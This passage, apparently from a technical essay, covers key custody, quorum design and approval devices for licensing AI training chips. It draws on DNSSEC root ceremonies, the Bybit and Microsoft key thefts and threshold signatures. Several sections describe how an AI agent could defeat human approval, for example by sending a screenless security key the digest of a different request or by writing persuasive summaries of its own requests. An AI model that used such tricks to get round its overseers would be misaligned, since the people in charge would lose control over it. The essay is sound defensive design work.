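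Both versions also rely on Google or Apple, whose servers must be available to issue attestations, so an outage would prevent new enrolments. Anyone who could misuse those companies' root keys could make a false device look genuine, and therefore belongs to the effective authority as counted in the previous section.

Phones once offered a better method called Android Protected Confirmation. A protected part of the processor displayed the request and signed the text together with evidence of what had appeared on the screen, so neither step depended on the main operating system. Google withdrew it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to bring back a similar feature.

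Apple has solved part of the problem with what its *Platform Security* guide calls secure intent. To pay with an iPhone that has Face ID, the user double-clicks the side button, which has a physical connection to the Secure Enclave, the chip's isolated security processor. According to Apple, even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the press. This makes the button a trusted input, unlike a tap on the touchscreen. However, the press conveys only a "yes". If a compromised operating system supplied the text in an approval app, a real press would approve whatever the attacker had hidden, as with a security key.

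### Signing each action with a security key

In July 2026 the security-key maker Yubico released version 5.8 of its YubiKey firmware, which can sign individual actions. A normal FIDO2 signature wraps the data in information about the login, so only FIDO2 software can check it. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that the new function signs exactly the bytes an application supplies. It uses a private key that never leaves the device and requires a touch for every signature. A company could therefore keep a signed record of each approval, which an auditor could check with standard tools.

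The marketing makes stronger claims. An article excerpted on the FIDO Alliance's website says that a touch now proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". In Yubico's announcement, the company's product chief presents the release as a way to verify human intent when AI agents do important work. The conditions of Theorem 7 support only part of these claims.

Condition (ii) looks achievable. Yubico's *Class PreviewSignGeneratedKey* describes how the YubiKey returns the new signing key inside an attestation object, which should let a service confirm the key's origin. Condition (i) fails because the YubiKey has no screen. The YubiKey usually receives only a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and nobody can reconstruct the text from it. An agent could show the key-holder a request for 6,000 chips and send the YubiKey the digest of a request for 10,000. The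 signature would prove that somebody touched the YubiKey while it was signing the larger request, but not that they consciously authorized that request.

Unlike ordinary FIDO2 signatures, the new signatures also do not cover the value that reports a touch, because the YubiKey signs the application's bytes unaltered. An auditor who has only the document, the signature and the public key therefore needs other evidence that this key demands a touch. The auditor cannot safely assume that every device does, because *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024), the original proposal for this function, included "possibly unattended" security keys among its uses.

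Per-action signing is a separate proposal from CTAP 2.3, the protocol version that arrived with the same firmware, although some of the publicity links the two. The list of CTAP 2.3 changes on the blog *self issued* does not include signing. CTAP 2.3 clarifies, among other things, how a contactless key establishes presence and how a user resets a key. Yubico warns developers not to use the signing function in production because its details will change. As of September 2026, no stable browser supported it, according to *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026).

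The lack of a screen on ordinary security keys is an old problem. The first version of the web standard had an optional extension that made the key display the text of a transaction, but browsers did not adopt it and the second version dropped it. In *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, Lindemann (2024) pointed out that keys without a display could not use the extension, and that the web still had no way to show and approve transactions other than payments. He proposed letting the browser show the text instead. That would help against a dishonest website, but not against an agent that controls the browser. In *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, a manufacturer of keys with screens argued that the browser need not display anything, as long as the text could reach the key.

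Another option is to send the request to a second device. Naveen Kaul of IBM, in a post on Yubico's website, describes a design in which an AI agent's riskier actions trigger a message to the responsible person. The message includes details such as the amount and recipient of a transfer, and the person reviews it and taps a YubiKey to approve. The companies involved claim that nobody can remotely manipulate the approval. Whether they are right depends on information missing from the post, particularly whether the agent can reach the device that displays the message and whether the YubiKey's signature covers the details shown.

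The Talisman uses the ordinary FIDO2 procedure, so the laboratory does not need to wait for a new kind of signature. The service puts the action into the login challenge. The device displays the action on its own screen and signs only after the user enters a PIN on its keypad.

### What the Bybit signers saw

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, one of the largest thefts on record. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer by signing with hardware devices. The authorized signers produced valid signatures, but they believed they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, because that is what the signing page on their computers showed.

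Investigators working for Bybit traced the misleading display to malicious code in the systems of Safe, the company that supplied the signing page, and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own infrastructure. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Stronger proof of presence would not have prevented the theft. Having several signers did not help either, because they all relied on a page from the same supplier.

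A hardware wallet has its own screen, which is enough to satisfy condition (i) in the comparison above. But a screen helps only if the person can understand what it shows, and wallets often display complicated transactions as codes that few people can interpret. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the person sees the message, but explicitly do not model how it is worded or whether the person interprets it correctly.

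The laboratory should therefore design the message as carefully as the device. "Permit training on 10,000 chips until 11:00 Thursday" can fit on a small screen, and a key-holder can compare it with what she expected. She could not tell from a job number or a digest what she was approving. Some decisions, such as a change to the approval service's code, are harder to express briefly. For those, the device might show the digest of a version she had already reviewed on an independent computer, although this would move part of the problem to that computer.

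### Attention and persuasion

A readable request on a trusted screen still achieves little if the key-holder approves everything. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its permission prompts. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. If two of every 1,000 requests were bad, someone who approved all of them without reading would be right 99.8% of the time. Judging whether users pay attention requires knowing how often they reject bad requests.

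Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that new users of the same coding agent let it proceed without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have replaced approval in advance with supervision during the work. That can be sensible for writing software, where mistakes are usually reversible, but it is a poor model for permissions whose effects nobody can undo.

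Older research on automation gives better evidence about errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer that was usually, but not always, right. Those with the computer missed events that it didn't flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In medicine, the review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. These studies involved advice rather than approvals, but an AI agent's request for approval is also a recommendation, and the agent usually appears to have more information than the reviewer.

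An agent may also be good at arguing for its request. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. It is unclear how well this carries over to a trained key-holder who expects to be manipulated, but it still seems unwise to let an agent write the text on which its own permission depends. Breckenridge and colleagues found that World's published software for human approval passes along the agent's own summary as the description of the action. The laboratory's approval service could instead fill in a fixed form with the number of chips, the duration and the change from the previous permission. Key-holders will sometimes also need reasons, which a colleague who has examined the request independently could provide.

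The usual reply to worries about inattention is that people take more care when requests are fewer and weightier. This is plausible, and the overloaded reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct warnings are an example of the opposite case. A key-holder who receives one request a day has time to read it and call a colleague about it, unlike someone handling 300.

But the evidence for the reply is mostly indirect, and some research points the other way. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reducing the number of requests does not necessarily make bad ones a larger share, and if the laboratory's key-holders approve a legitimate run every day for two years, they may well stop expecting anything else.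 Searching an image is, however, quite different from reading one sentence about a training run.

I would expect fewer requests to help, though not by enough to justify relying on it without a test.

The laboratory could test its key-holders by occasionally sending them a request with a deliberate error, such as the wrong number of chips, in a drill where approval has no effect. The share of errors they catch would be a better measure of how carefully they check requests than the number of signatures.

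## How authority keys are made, stored and replaced

The laboratory has to account for every copy of its private keys, from when they are generated until the last copy is destroyed, because an attentive key-holder offers no protection once someone else has a copy of her key. Few organisations publish how they do this. One of the most detailed public records concerns the key at the top of the internet's domain name system, and it covers a jammed safe, a pandemic and two replacements of the key.

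### The key at the root of the internet

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures that let a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) reject forged answers. The signatures form a chain up to the root zone, the directory at the top of the system, and resolvers store the root's public key as their trust anchor. Anyone who stole the matching private key and could tamper with network traffic could make false addresses look genuine.

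An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, looks after this key as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Engineers call it the key-signing key (KSK) because it signs other keys. Verisign operates those other keys and uses them to sign the zone. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, people usually gather four times a year to use the KSK, and at a typical gathering they sign Verisign's keys for a three-month period. Between gatherings, software does the everyday signing and the KSK stays in a switched-off machine inside a safe.

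### From generation to destruction

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows staff to generate a KSK only at a planned key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure, in a secure facility. The two facilities are in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Software inside an HSM generates the key, but people have to be in the room to confirm which HSM was used and to make sure that nobody substitutes another public key when it is exported. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) provides for internal, external and staff witnesses. IANA also publishes the scripts and recordings so that outsiders can check the ceremony.

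Each facility keeps its HSMs in a safe and the smart cards that activate them in safe deposit boxes. Each site has seven crypto officers, who must be independent of ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, and each officer takes home the metal key to one box. An officer therefore cannot use the card at home, and staff would have to break into the box to reach it without the officer. The cards also need a PIN, but the policy sets it to 11223344 on every card and publishes it, so the protection comes from restricting physical access to the cards.

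Three of the seven officers must insert their cards before the KSK can be used, and enough of them must stay while the HSM is active. Software can prepare the material for signing and check its format. But an HSM without a trusted display, like a security key without a screen, can't reliably show people what it is signing, so the staff must separately authenticate the keys they receive from Verisign. They can use a chain of proof from the previous set of keys or rely on representatives they recognise. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, which limits the damage from a wrong one.

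Backup starts at the generation ceremony, where the HSM encrypts the new key and staff put copies on two smart cards or two backup HSMs for each facility. They seal these devices in numbered tamper-evident bags and carry one set to the other site. If they lose track of any copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and may never put it into service. A key in service may not leave the facilities on any device, so copies travel between sites only before the key has any authority. Seven other outsiders hold pieces of the secret that protects the backups. Any five could restore the secret after a disaster, and all seven must prove every year that they still have their pieces.

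A replaced key remains in storage for 30 days, after which staff must destroy it at each site's next ceremony. The policy forbids archive copies. Staff deleted the original 2010 key at two ceremonies in May and August 2019, when they also destroyed the oldest HSMs. Software can erase a key from a working module, but witnesses can more easily confirm that a module has been destroyed.

The laboratory could adopt most of IANA's procedures for the key behind its permissions. It would still have to work out who holds effective authority, because a committee maintains IANA's policy and can approve exceptions to it.

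### A safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, during routine maintenance at El Segundo, staff found a fault that prevented them from opening one of the safes. They had planned the fortieth root KSK ceremony for the next day. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) announced the postponement on IANA's behalf and said the ceremony might move to Culpeper, which had a complete replica of the facility.

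A specialist locksmith eventually drilled out the lock, The Register (2020) reported. The work began on a Friday morning and lasted into Saturday, and *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) gave a new starting time just over three days after the original one. The incident shows that someone with tools, time and permission to make noise can get into a safe. They would have trouble hiding the break-in, though, and would still need three officers to use the HSM.

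IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reasonably ruled out any interruption to DNSSEC. The ceremony was for the quarter starting on April 1, so IANA still had seven weeks to hold it. The laboratory would have no such margin with daily permissions, and three days without access to its keys would idle all 10,000 chips for at least two days. It could sign permissions a month ahead, but it would then have to guard a stock of valid permissions, and some could still be usable after the key-holders had changed their minds.

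The pandemic forced IANA to make this trade. Its officers could not travel to the next ceremony, in April 2020. IANA moved it from Culpeper to El Segundo with minimal staff, and four of the outside representatives sent in their safe deposit keys so that employees could act for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The participants produced signatures covering nine months instead of three. According to the policy's change log, IANA had revised the rule on additional signatures 16 days earlier.

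This was probably the right decision under the circumstances, and IANA announced it in advance, but for that one ceremony employees held the keys that the rule normally keeps away from them. An insider could use a similar emergency provision to run the laboratory's chips without the key-holders. The laboratory could reasonably let staff stand in for absent key-holders to stop a run but not to grant permissions, even if the chips then sit idle.

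### The replacement of October 2026

Replacing the KSK takes years because resolvers worldwide need the new public key before the old one stops being used for signing. An HSM generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024, and IANA published it in the root zone on January 11, 2025. Resolvers that follow the automatic procedure trust a new key after observing it for 30 days. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) described a planned standby period of nearly two years, which gave software makers time to distribute the key by other routes.

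The switch took place on October 11, 2026. ICANN had found beforehand that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status recognised the new key. Four days after the switch, it announced that the replacement had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japanese domain names. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints on user forums. One came from an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up. The other concerned an ASUS router whose firmware contained only the old key. Forum posts are a poor measure of how many systems failed, but a large outage would probably have been noticed.

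IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027 and to start deleting it that April. By the time of the switch, the old key had been signing for eight years, although the policy estimates five years of use. Staff had already generated a successor in April 2023 and imported it at the second site, but it never went into service. ICANN attributes the slow pace to the pandemic and to an upgrade to new HSMs, which required a new key. Keeping a key inside an HSM makes it harder to steal, but apparently also makes it harder to move to new hardware.

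The first replacement was also late. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) describes how the organisation postponed it from October 2017 to October 2018 because of confusing signals about whether resolvers were ready. ICANN could wait because nobody had stolen the old key. A laboratory that discovered a theft would have to replace its key immediately, so it should have a successor ready in advance.

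In the automatic procedure, resolvers accept the new key because the old one has signed it, so a thief with the old key could introduce a new key of their own. The 30-day wait exists largely to give the rightful operator time to notice.

### A Microsoft key that outlived its retirement date

In 2023 hackers whom US investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, among them senior US officials. They had a private key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens, the passes that an online service accepts as proof of a login. With it they could make valid tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that studied major cyber incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

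Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage. No automatic alert warned anyone that an old key was still valid. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software caused business email to accept its signatures too.

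Nobody has publicly explained how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, an automatic copy of a failed computer's memory. The company later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and the Board reported that Microsoft did not know how or when the theft happened. The hackers signed tokens on their own computers, so the key probably once existed somewhere in a form that a person or program could copy. Microsoft has since said that it keeps such keys in HSMs and replaces them automatically.

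The root key also stayed in use longer than its managers expected, so age alone does not explain the difference between the two cases. IANA could list every copy of its key and every use of it, whereas Microsoft could not reconstruct the history of a key that software had used continuously for years. A laboratory that issues permissions automatically every day would be closer to Microsoft's position, unless it kept the key in an HSM and compared the HSM's signature count with its own records.

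### Destroying the power to change the rules

The organisation that owns an HSM can usually change its rules, for example by installing new firmware. Some operators give up that power by destroying the credentials needed to make such changes.

Apple does this with the modules behind iCloud Keychain, which stores users' passwords. A customer who has lost every device can recover the passwords with an old device's passcode. That passcode may have only six digits, so an attacker with unlimited guesses would need at most a million attempts. The modules allow ten, then destroy the customer's recovery record. Apple's *Platform Security* guide states that the company has destroyed the smart cards needed to change the firmware that enforces this limit. The modules delete their private key if anyone tries to change the firmware or access the key.

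If Apple's account is accurate, it therefore could not raise the limit for a thief, a government or its own engineers, or repair a mistake in the firmware. It would have to set up new modules and ask customers to register again, which most could do because they still have a working device with their passwords on it. Outsiders largely have to trust that Apple destroyed the cards, whereas IANA's witnesses can watch. Even witnesses can only confirm that somebody shredded the cards in front of them, and cannot rule out that another card exists.

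The laboratory could set its HSM to require three of five key-holders for a permission and then destroy the credentials for changing that rule. No administrator or AI agent could then reduce the requirement to one key-holder, and neither could the key-holders themselves under pressure. But key-holders change jobs, and if the laboratory could not enrol replacements, the third departure would leave only two, too few to permit another run. If it could enrol replacements, whoever controlled enrolment could appoint three allies and get any permission. The laboratory would probably have to keep the power to enrol replacements, guard it with a larger quorum, and destroy only the credentials for installing new firmware.

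Destruction also restricts only that one module, so the laboratory's administrators could buy a second HSM, give it looser rules and connect the approval service to it instead. This would not work if the chips accepted only signatures made with the first module's key.

### Public keys that nobody can replace

Petrie would build the public key into the chip's circuits, partly because somebody could write the wrong key if it were added after manufacture. But such a chip resembles the ASUS router, except that no firmware update could fix it. If a thief obtained the private key, the thief could issue unlimited valid licences, and nobody could make the chips reject them. If the authorizer lost every copy of the private key, the chips would never run again.

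Building several public keys into a chip can reduce the risk from theft or loss of the private keys, depending on how many are needed to license the chip. Suppose that over a chip's life each private key has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss, independently of the others. If any one of three keys can license the chip, the chance of losing all of them is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets a usable key rises to about 3%. If the chip needs all three, the chance that a thief gets them all is one in a million, but the chance of losing at least one rises to about 3%. Requiring two of the three would lower both risks. The assumption of independence is generous, though, because the same staff may guard all three keys in the same model of HSM.

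Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 1,000, a thief who stole one key could run a tenth of the laboratory's cluster. The ten keys would need separate custody, since a thief could otherwise take them all in a single break-in. Chips would be less likely than Microsoft's email service to accept the wrong key, because each circuit would contain only its own batch's key. But the factory would have to alter the pattern it prints on the chips for each new key, so batches would probably be much larger than 1,000.

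Planning for a key's replacement is harder. The manufacturer could build a second public key into each chip, with its private half sealed at another site. If the first private key were stolen, the holders of the second would sign an order retiring the first, and each chip would record the order in an antifuse, a tiny component that can change state only once. Petrie notes, discussing another use of antifuses, that writing to them takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, which an attacker might be able to disable. Retiring a key would therefore work in a cooperative data centre but might fail on stolen chips.

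A chip's licensing system could also copy the two levels of the DNS root. The private key matching the one in the chip would then sign only a licensing key, once a quarter, and could be kept in a safe the rest of the time. In Petrie's design, that private key must always be available, because each circuit checks every licence directly against the key in the chip. With two levels, each circuit would have to check two signatures, and a chip without a reliable clock would need another way to tell when the quarter had ended.

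### Lost keys and stolen keys

How many copies the laboratory should keep depends on what a key can do.

| What the key does | If every copy is gone | If a thief has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Permits operation | The chips stop when their permissions expire, permanently if they accept no other key | The thief can run any chip that accepts the key |
| Only stops operation | Nobody can end a run early, though a default-off run still ends at expiry | The thief can cause needless stops, which the laboratory would quickly notice |
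| Changes the rules | The rules stay as they are, including any mistakes | The thief can take over both other powers |

A key that only stops the chips can exist in many copies, held by staff on every shift and at a second site, because a needless stop does limited harm. A key that permits operation should have only a few well-guarded backups, kept in different places. If one key did both jobs, the laboratory would have to guard it as a permission key, and the people who most need to stop a run might not have it.

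This advice assumes a default-off design. If chips instead run until someone orders a halt, losing the stopping key means losing the override, perhaps without anyone noticing until they need it. A sensible precaution for such a design would be to check every year that share-holders still have their pieces, as IANA does.

### Signatures that must last as long as the chip

The two common types of digital signature, RSA and elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA, depend on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key, without access to the safe where the private key is stored. Nobody is known to have one, but a chip made in 2027 may still be running in the mid-2030s.

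The DNS root can postpone dealing with the threat from quantum computers because it can change its keys. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and phase out RSA in 2029. Like RSA, ECDSA does not resist quantum computers. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger, and Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* notes that they can exceed the usual size limit for a DNS answer. It also notes that Cloudflare began checking them on its public resolver only in September 2026.

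Signature size matters less inside a data centre. An ECDSA signature typically takes 64 bytes. Of the quantum-resistant schemes that NIST standardised in 2024, ML-DSA needs at least 2,420 bytes and SLH-DSA at least 7,856. If each of the laboratory's 10,000 chips contained 1,000 of Petrie's checking circuits, one round of licences would need ten million signatures. These would total 640 megabytes with ECDSA, 24 gigabytes with ML-DSA and 79 gigabytes with SLH-DSA, all of which a cluster's network could handle. The circuit is probably the larger obstacle, since Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per circuit assumes ECDSA. SLH-DSA is attractive for a key that nobody can replace because it relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades, whereas ML-DSA relies on newer mathematical assumptions.

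Petrie proposes using different algorithms for different circuits on the same chip, several of them quantum-resistant, so that the chip's security doesn't depend entirely on one scheme. Much of the chip would stay locked even if a thief broke ECDSA. The authorizer would have to keep all the corresponding keys safe, because losing any of them would disable the chip.

Some circuits could share a secret with the authorizer instead of using public keys. This avoids the known quantum attacks on public keys, but it puts secrets on the chip, where an attacker with the right equipment might read them. Petrie would therefore make each secret unique. If a tenth of the laboratory's circuits worked this way, the authorizer would have to store, back up and eventually destroy a million secrets.

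## Dividing a key among several holders

Careful storage does not stop a person with access to a key from misusing it. The laboratory therefore wants any three of its five key-holders to agree before its chips may run. It could split one key into shares, require three separate signatures, or have three holders jointly produce one signature. These methods differ in where a complete key exists and in whether anyone can later tell who took part.

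### Splitting a key with a line

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the best-known way to split a secret. In its simplest version, each holder gets one point on a straight line, and any two holders can recover the key because it takes two points to determine the line.

Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. It gives the five holders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16), (4, 19) and (5, 22). If holders 1 and 3 compare points, they see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone learns almost nothing, because lines through (1, 10) can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

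To require k holders, the computer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1, in which s is the key and holder i receives f(i):

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Any k holders can then recover the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results:

s = Σ wᵢ f(i) (mod p), where wᵢ is the product of j / (j − i) over the other participating holders j

For holders 1 and 3 in the example, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2, and 10 × 3/2 − 16 × 1/2 = 7.

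The computer can also refresh the shares without changing the key. If it adds the line y = 2x, holder 1's point becomes (1, 12) and holder 3's becomes (3, 22), which still give 7. A thief who combined holder 1's old point with holder 3's new one would get 4. But the holders must destroy their old shares, because any two old shares still give the key.

This method is weak because the complete key exists when the computer splits it and again whenever the holders recombine it. Anyone who controls the computer at either moment can copy the key and then use it without the holders. Splitting is therefore better for backups than for a permission that the laboratory issues every day. The managers of the DNS root use it for backups.

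### Counting signatures or making one together

With separate signatures, each holder has an independent private key. The enforcement point stores the five public keys and a threshold of three, and it accepts a permission once three different keys have signed the same message. There is no master key to steal, and the signatures show which three keys were used. The same five keys can work for every kind of override, since the enforcement point can require two signatures for a stop order and four for a change of rules.

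The stored list and the number three then become the obvious targets for an attacker, as with the console's approval service. Making them permanent in hardware would protect them, but the chips could then never accept a new key-holder.

A threshold signature avoids that difficulty because the enforcement point needs only one public key for the whole group. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) defines a (t, n) scheme by four algorithms. The first sets the parameters, and the second creates the public key and a secret share for each of n holders. The third produces a signature from a message and at least t shares, and the fourth verifies the signature using only the message and the public key. A scheme is "t-private" if no group of fewer than t holders learns anything from taking part that it could not have computed from its own data.

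The line from the earlier example shows how holders can use a key without assembling it. In a toy signature scheme, the signature is the key multiplied by a number computed from the message. If that number is 4, the correct signature is 7 × 4 = 28. Holder 1 multiplies 10 by 4 and sends 40, and holder 3 multiplies 16 by 4 and sends 64. The combining computer applies the same weights as before and gets 40 × 3/2 − 64 × 1/2 = 28. Anyone could divide this signature by 4 to find the key, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse. The holders' devices can also generate their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists anywhere.

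According to *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024), efficient threshold signatures stay the same size, and take the same time to check, however many people sign. The usual drawback is a loss of accountability. *A Cryptographic Study of Some Digital Signature Schemes* warns that if enough holders collude, nobody can trace who signed. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes schemes that reveal every signer from schemes that reveal none, and describes a design by Boneh and Komlo that combines the two, so that outsiders cannot see who signed but someone with a tracing key can.

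| Method | Where the complete key exists | What the enforcement point stores | Who can see which holders took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's secret sharing | On one computer at creation and at every use | One public key | Only people who watched or logged the recombination |
| Separate signatures | Nowhere, since each holder has an independent key | Every holder's public key and the required number | Anyone with the signatures and the public keys |
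| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders generate it jointly | One public key | Depends on the scheme: everyone, nobody or a tracer |

The laboratory should probably count separate signatures for most decisions, because an investigator will want to know who approved a run. Threshold signatures suit chips with a built-in public key, since the laboratory could replace a departing holder by issuing new shares of the same key. However, the weighting method depends on algebraic structure that hash-based schemes such as SLH-DSA lack, so the quantum-resistant scheme best suited to a permanent key is among the hardest to share this way.

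### The odds for five holders

A larger quorum makes misuse harder and lockout more likely. To put numbers on this, let c be the probability that an attacker controls a given holder's key, whether by theft, bribery or deception, and let u be the probability that the holder is unavailable when needed. If the holders are independent of one another, a k-of-n quorum carries these two risks:

P(attacker can act) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

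P(lockout) = Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With c = 0.05, an attacker's chance against a three-of-five quorum is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. The next table also assumes u = 0.10. Both probabilities are illustrative.

| Quorum | Attacker can act | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
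| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five holders instead of one cuts the attacker's chance almost 200-fold and keeps the chance of lockout below 1%. If the laboratory needs a new permission every day, the 0.86% chance of lockout is still a nuisance, because it amounts to about three days a year. A four-of-seven quorum would reduce both risks further, giving an attacker a 0.02% chance and locking the laboratory out 0.27% of the time.

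### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading conferences on cryptography, experienced a lockout because its quorum required every key holder. It had arranged to elect three directors and four officers using Helios, a voting system that adds up encrypted ballots so that only the total needs decrypting (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts, so two trustees could not collude to read individual votes.

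After voting closed in November 2025, two trustees supplied their parts of the key, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, so nobody could read the result. The IACR voided the election and reran it from November 21 to December 20 with the same candidates and electoral roll (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Yung resigned as a trustee. He had helped invent share refreshing in 1991, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the loss.

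heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptologists had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the new election the IACR adopted a two-of-three quorum and promised trustees clearer written procedures. With the same illustrative probabilities as for the laboratory, this change cuts the chance of lockout from 27% to 2.8%, but raises an attacker's chance from 0.01% to 0.7%. Readers commenting on Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, noticed the problem at once. Two trustees can now collude, which is exactly what the old rule was meant to prevent.

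The IACR could have protected against both two colluding trustees and one lost key by adding a fourth trustee and letting any three decrypt. The quorum must be one larger than the number of colluders it should withstand, and the group must exceed the quorum by the number of lost keys it should survive. The software may have been an obstacle, since speakers on Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) say that Helios did not support decryption by only some of the trustees.

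The mistake delayed the IACR by only about a month because its members could vote again. A laboratory could not recover this way if its chips accepted no other key.

### When holders fail together

The calculation assumes that problems affect each holder independently. At the laboratory, however, all five holders may work in the same building, have the same employer, and use the same model of approval device. A fire could shut all five out, a director could pressure all of them, and a flaw in the device could expose every key.

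Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds such a flaw, on top of the independent risks. An attacker's chance of defeating three-of-five rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. For five-of-five it rises from 0.00003% to 1%, so requiring two more signatures now barely reduces the risk. Similarly, if the holders keep their devices in the building, a 1% chance that it is inaccessible would raise the risk of lockout for three-of-five from 0.86% to 1.8%.

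The laboratory would do better to limit what the holders have in common. No single building, employer or device model should account for enough holders to form a quorum, or for so many that the rest cannot form one. In a three-of-five scheme, that means no more than two holders for each, so the laboratory would need at least three buildings, three device models and three employers. It would therefore have to give some keys to outsiders, and choosing suitable institutions is a separate problem.

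The mathematics behind the signatures can also be a shared weakness. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme under review at NIST. HAWK's designers later withdrew it. HAWK was only a candidate, and its failure does not mean that established schemes are about to fall. But if all five holders used the same scheme and someone broke it, the attacker could forge all five signatures. Holders who sign separately can reduce this risk by using different schemes, but a threshold signature doesn't allow this because the whole group depends on one public key and one scheme.

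### Fewer people to stop, more to change the rules

Stopping a run, permitting one and changing the rules carry different costs when something goes wrong, so they should have different quorums. Let A be the damage if an attacker uses a power, and B the damage if the laboratory cannot use it when needed. Raising the quorum from k to k + 1 defeats an attacker who controls exactly k keys, but it adds a lockout whenever exactly k holders are available. The higher quorum is therefore worth having if

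A × C(n, k) cᵏ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > B × C(n, k) (1 − u)ᵏ uⁿ⁻ᵏ

The C(n, k) terms cancel, leaving

A / B > ((1 − u) / c)ᵏ × (u / (1 − c))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This assumes one legitimate need for each opportunity to attack, and an attacker who always takes it. The best quorums for five holders, with the same probabilities as before, are as follows.

| Damage from misuse compared with damage from lockout (A / B) | Best quorum |
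|---|---|
| Less than 1/450 | 1 of 5 |
| 1/450 to 0.4 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.4 to 65 | 3 of 5 |
| 65 to 11,000 | 4 of 5 |
| More than 11,000 | 5 of 5 |

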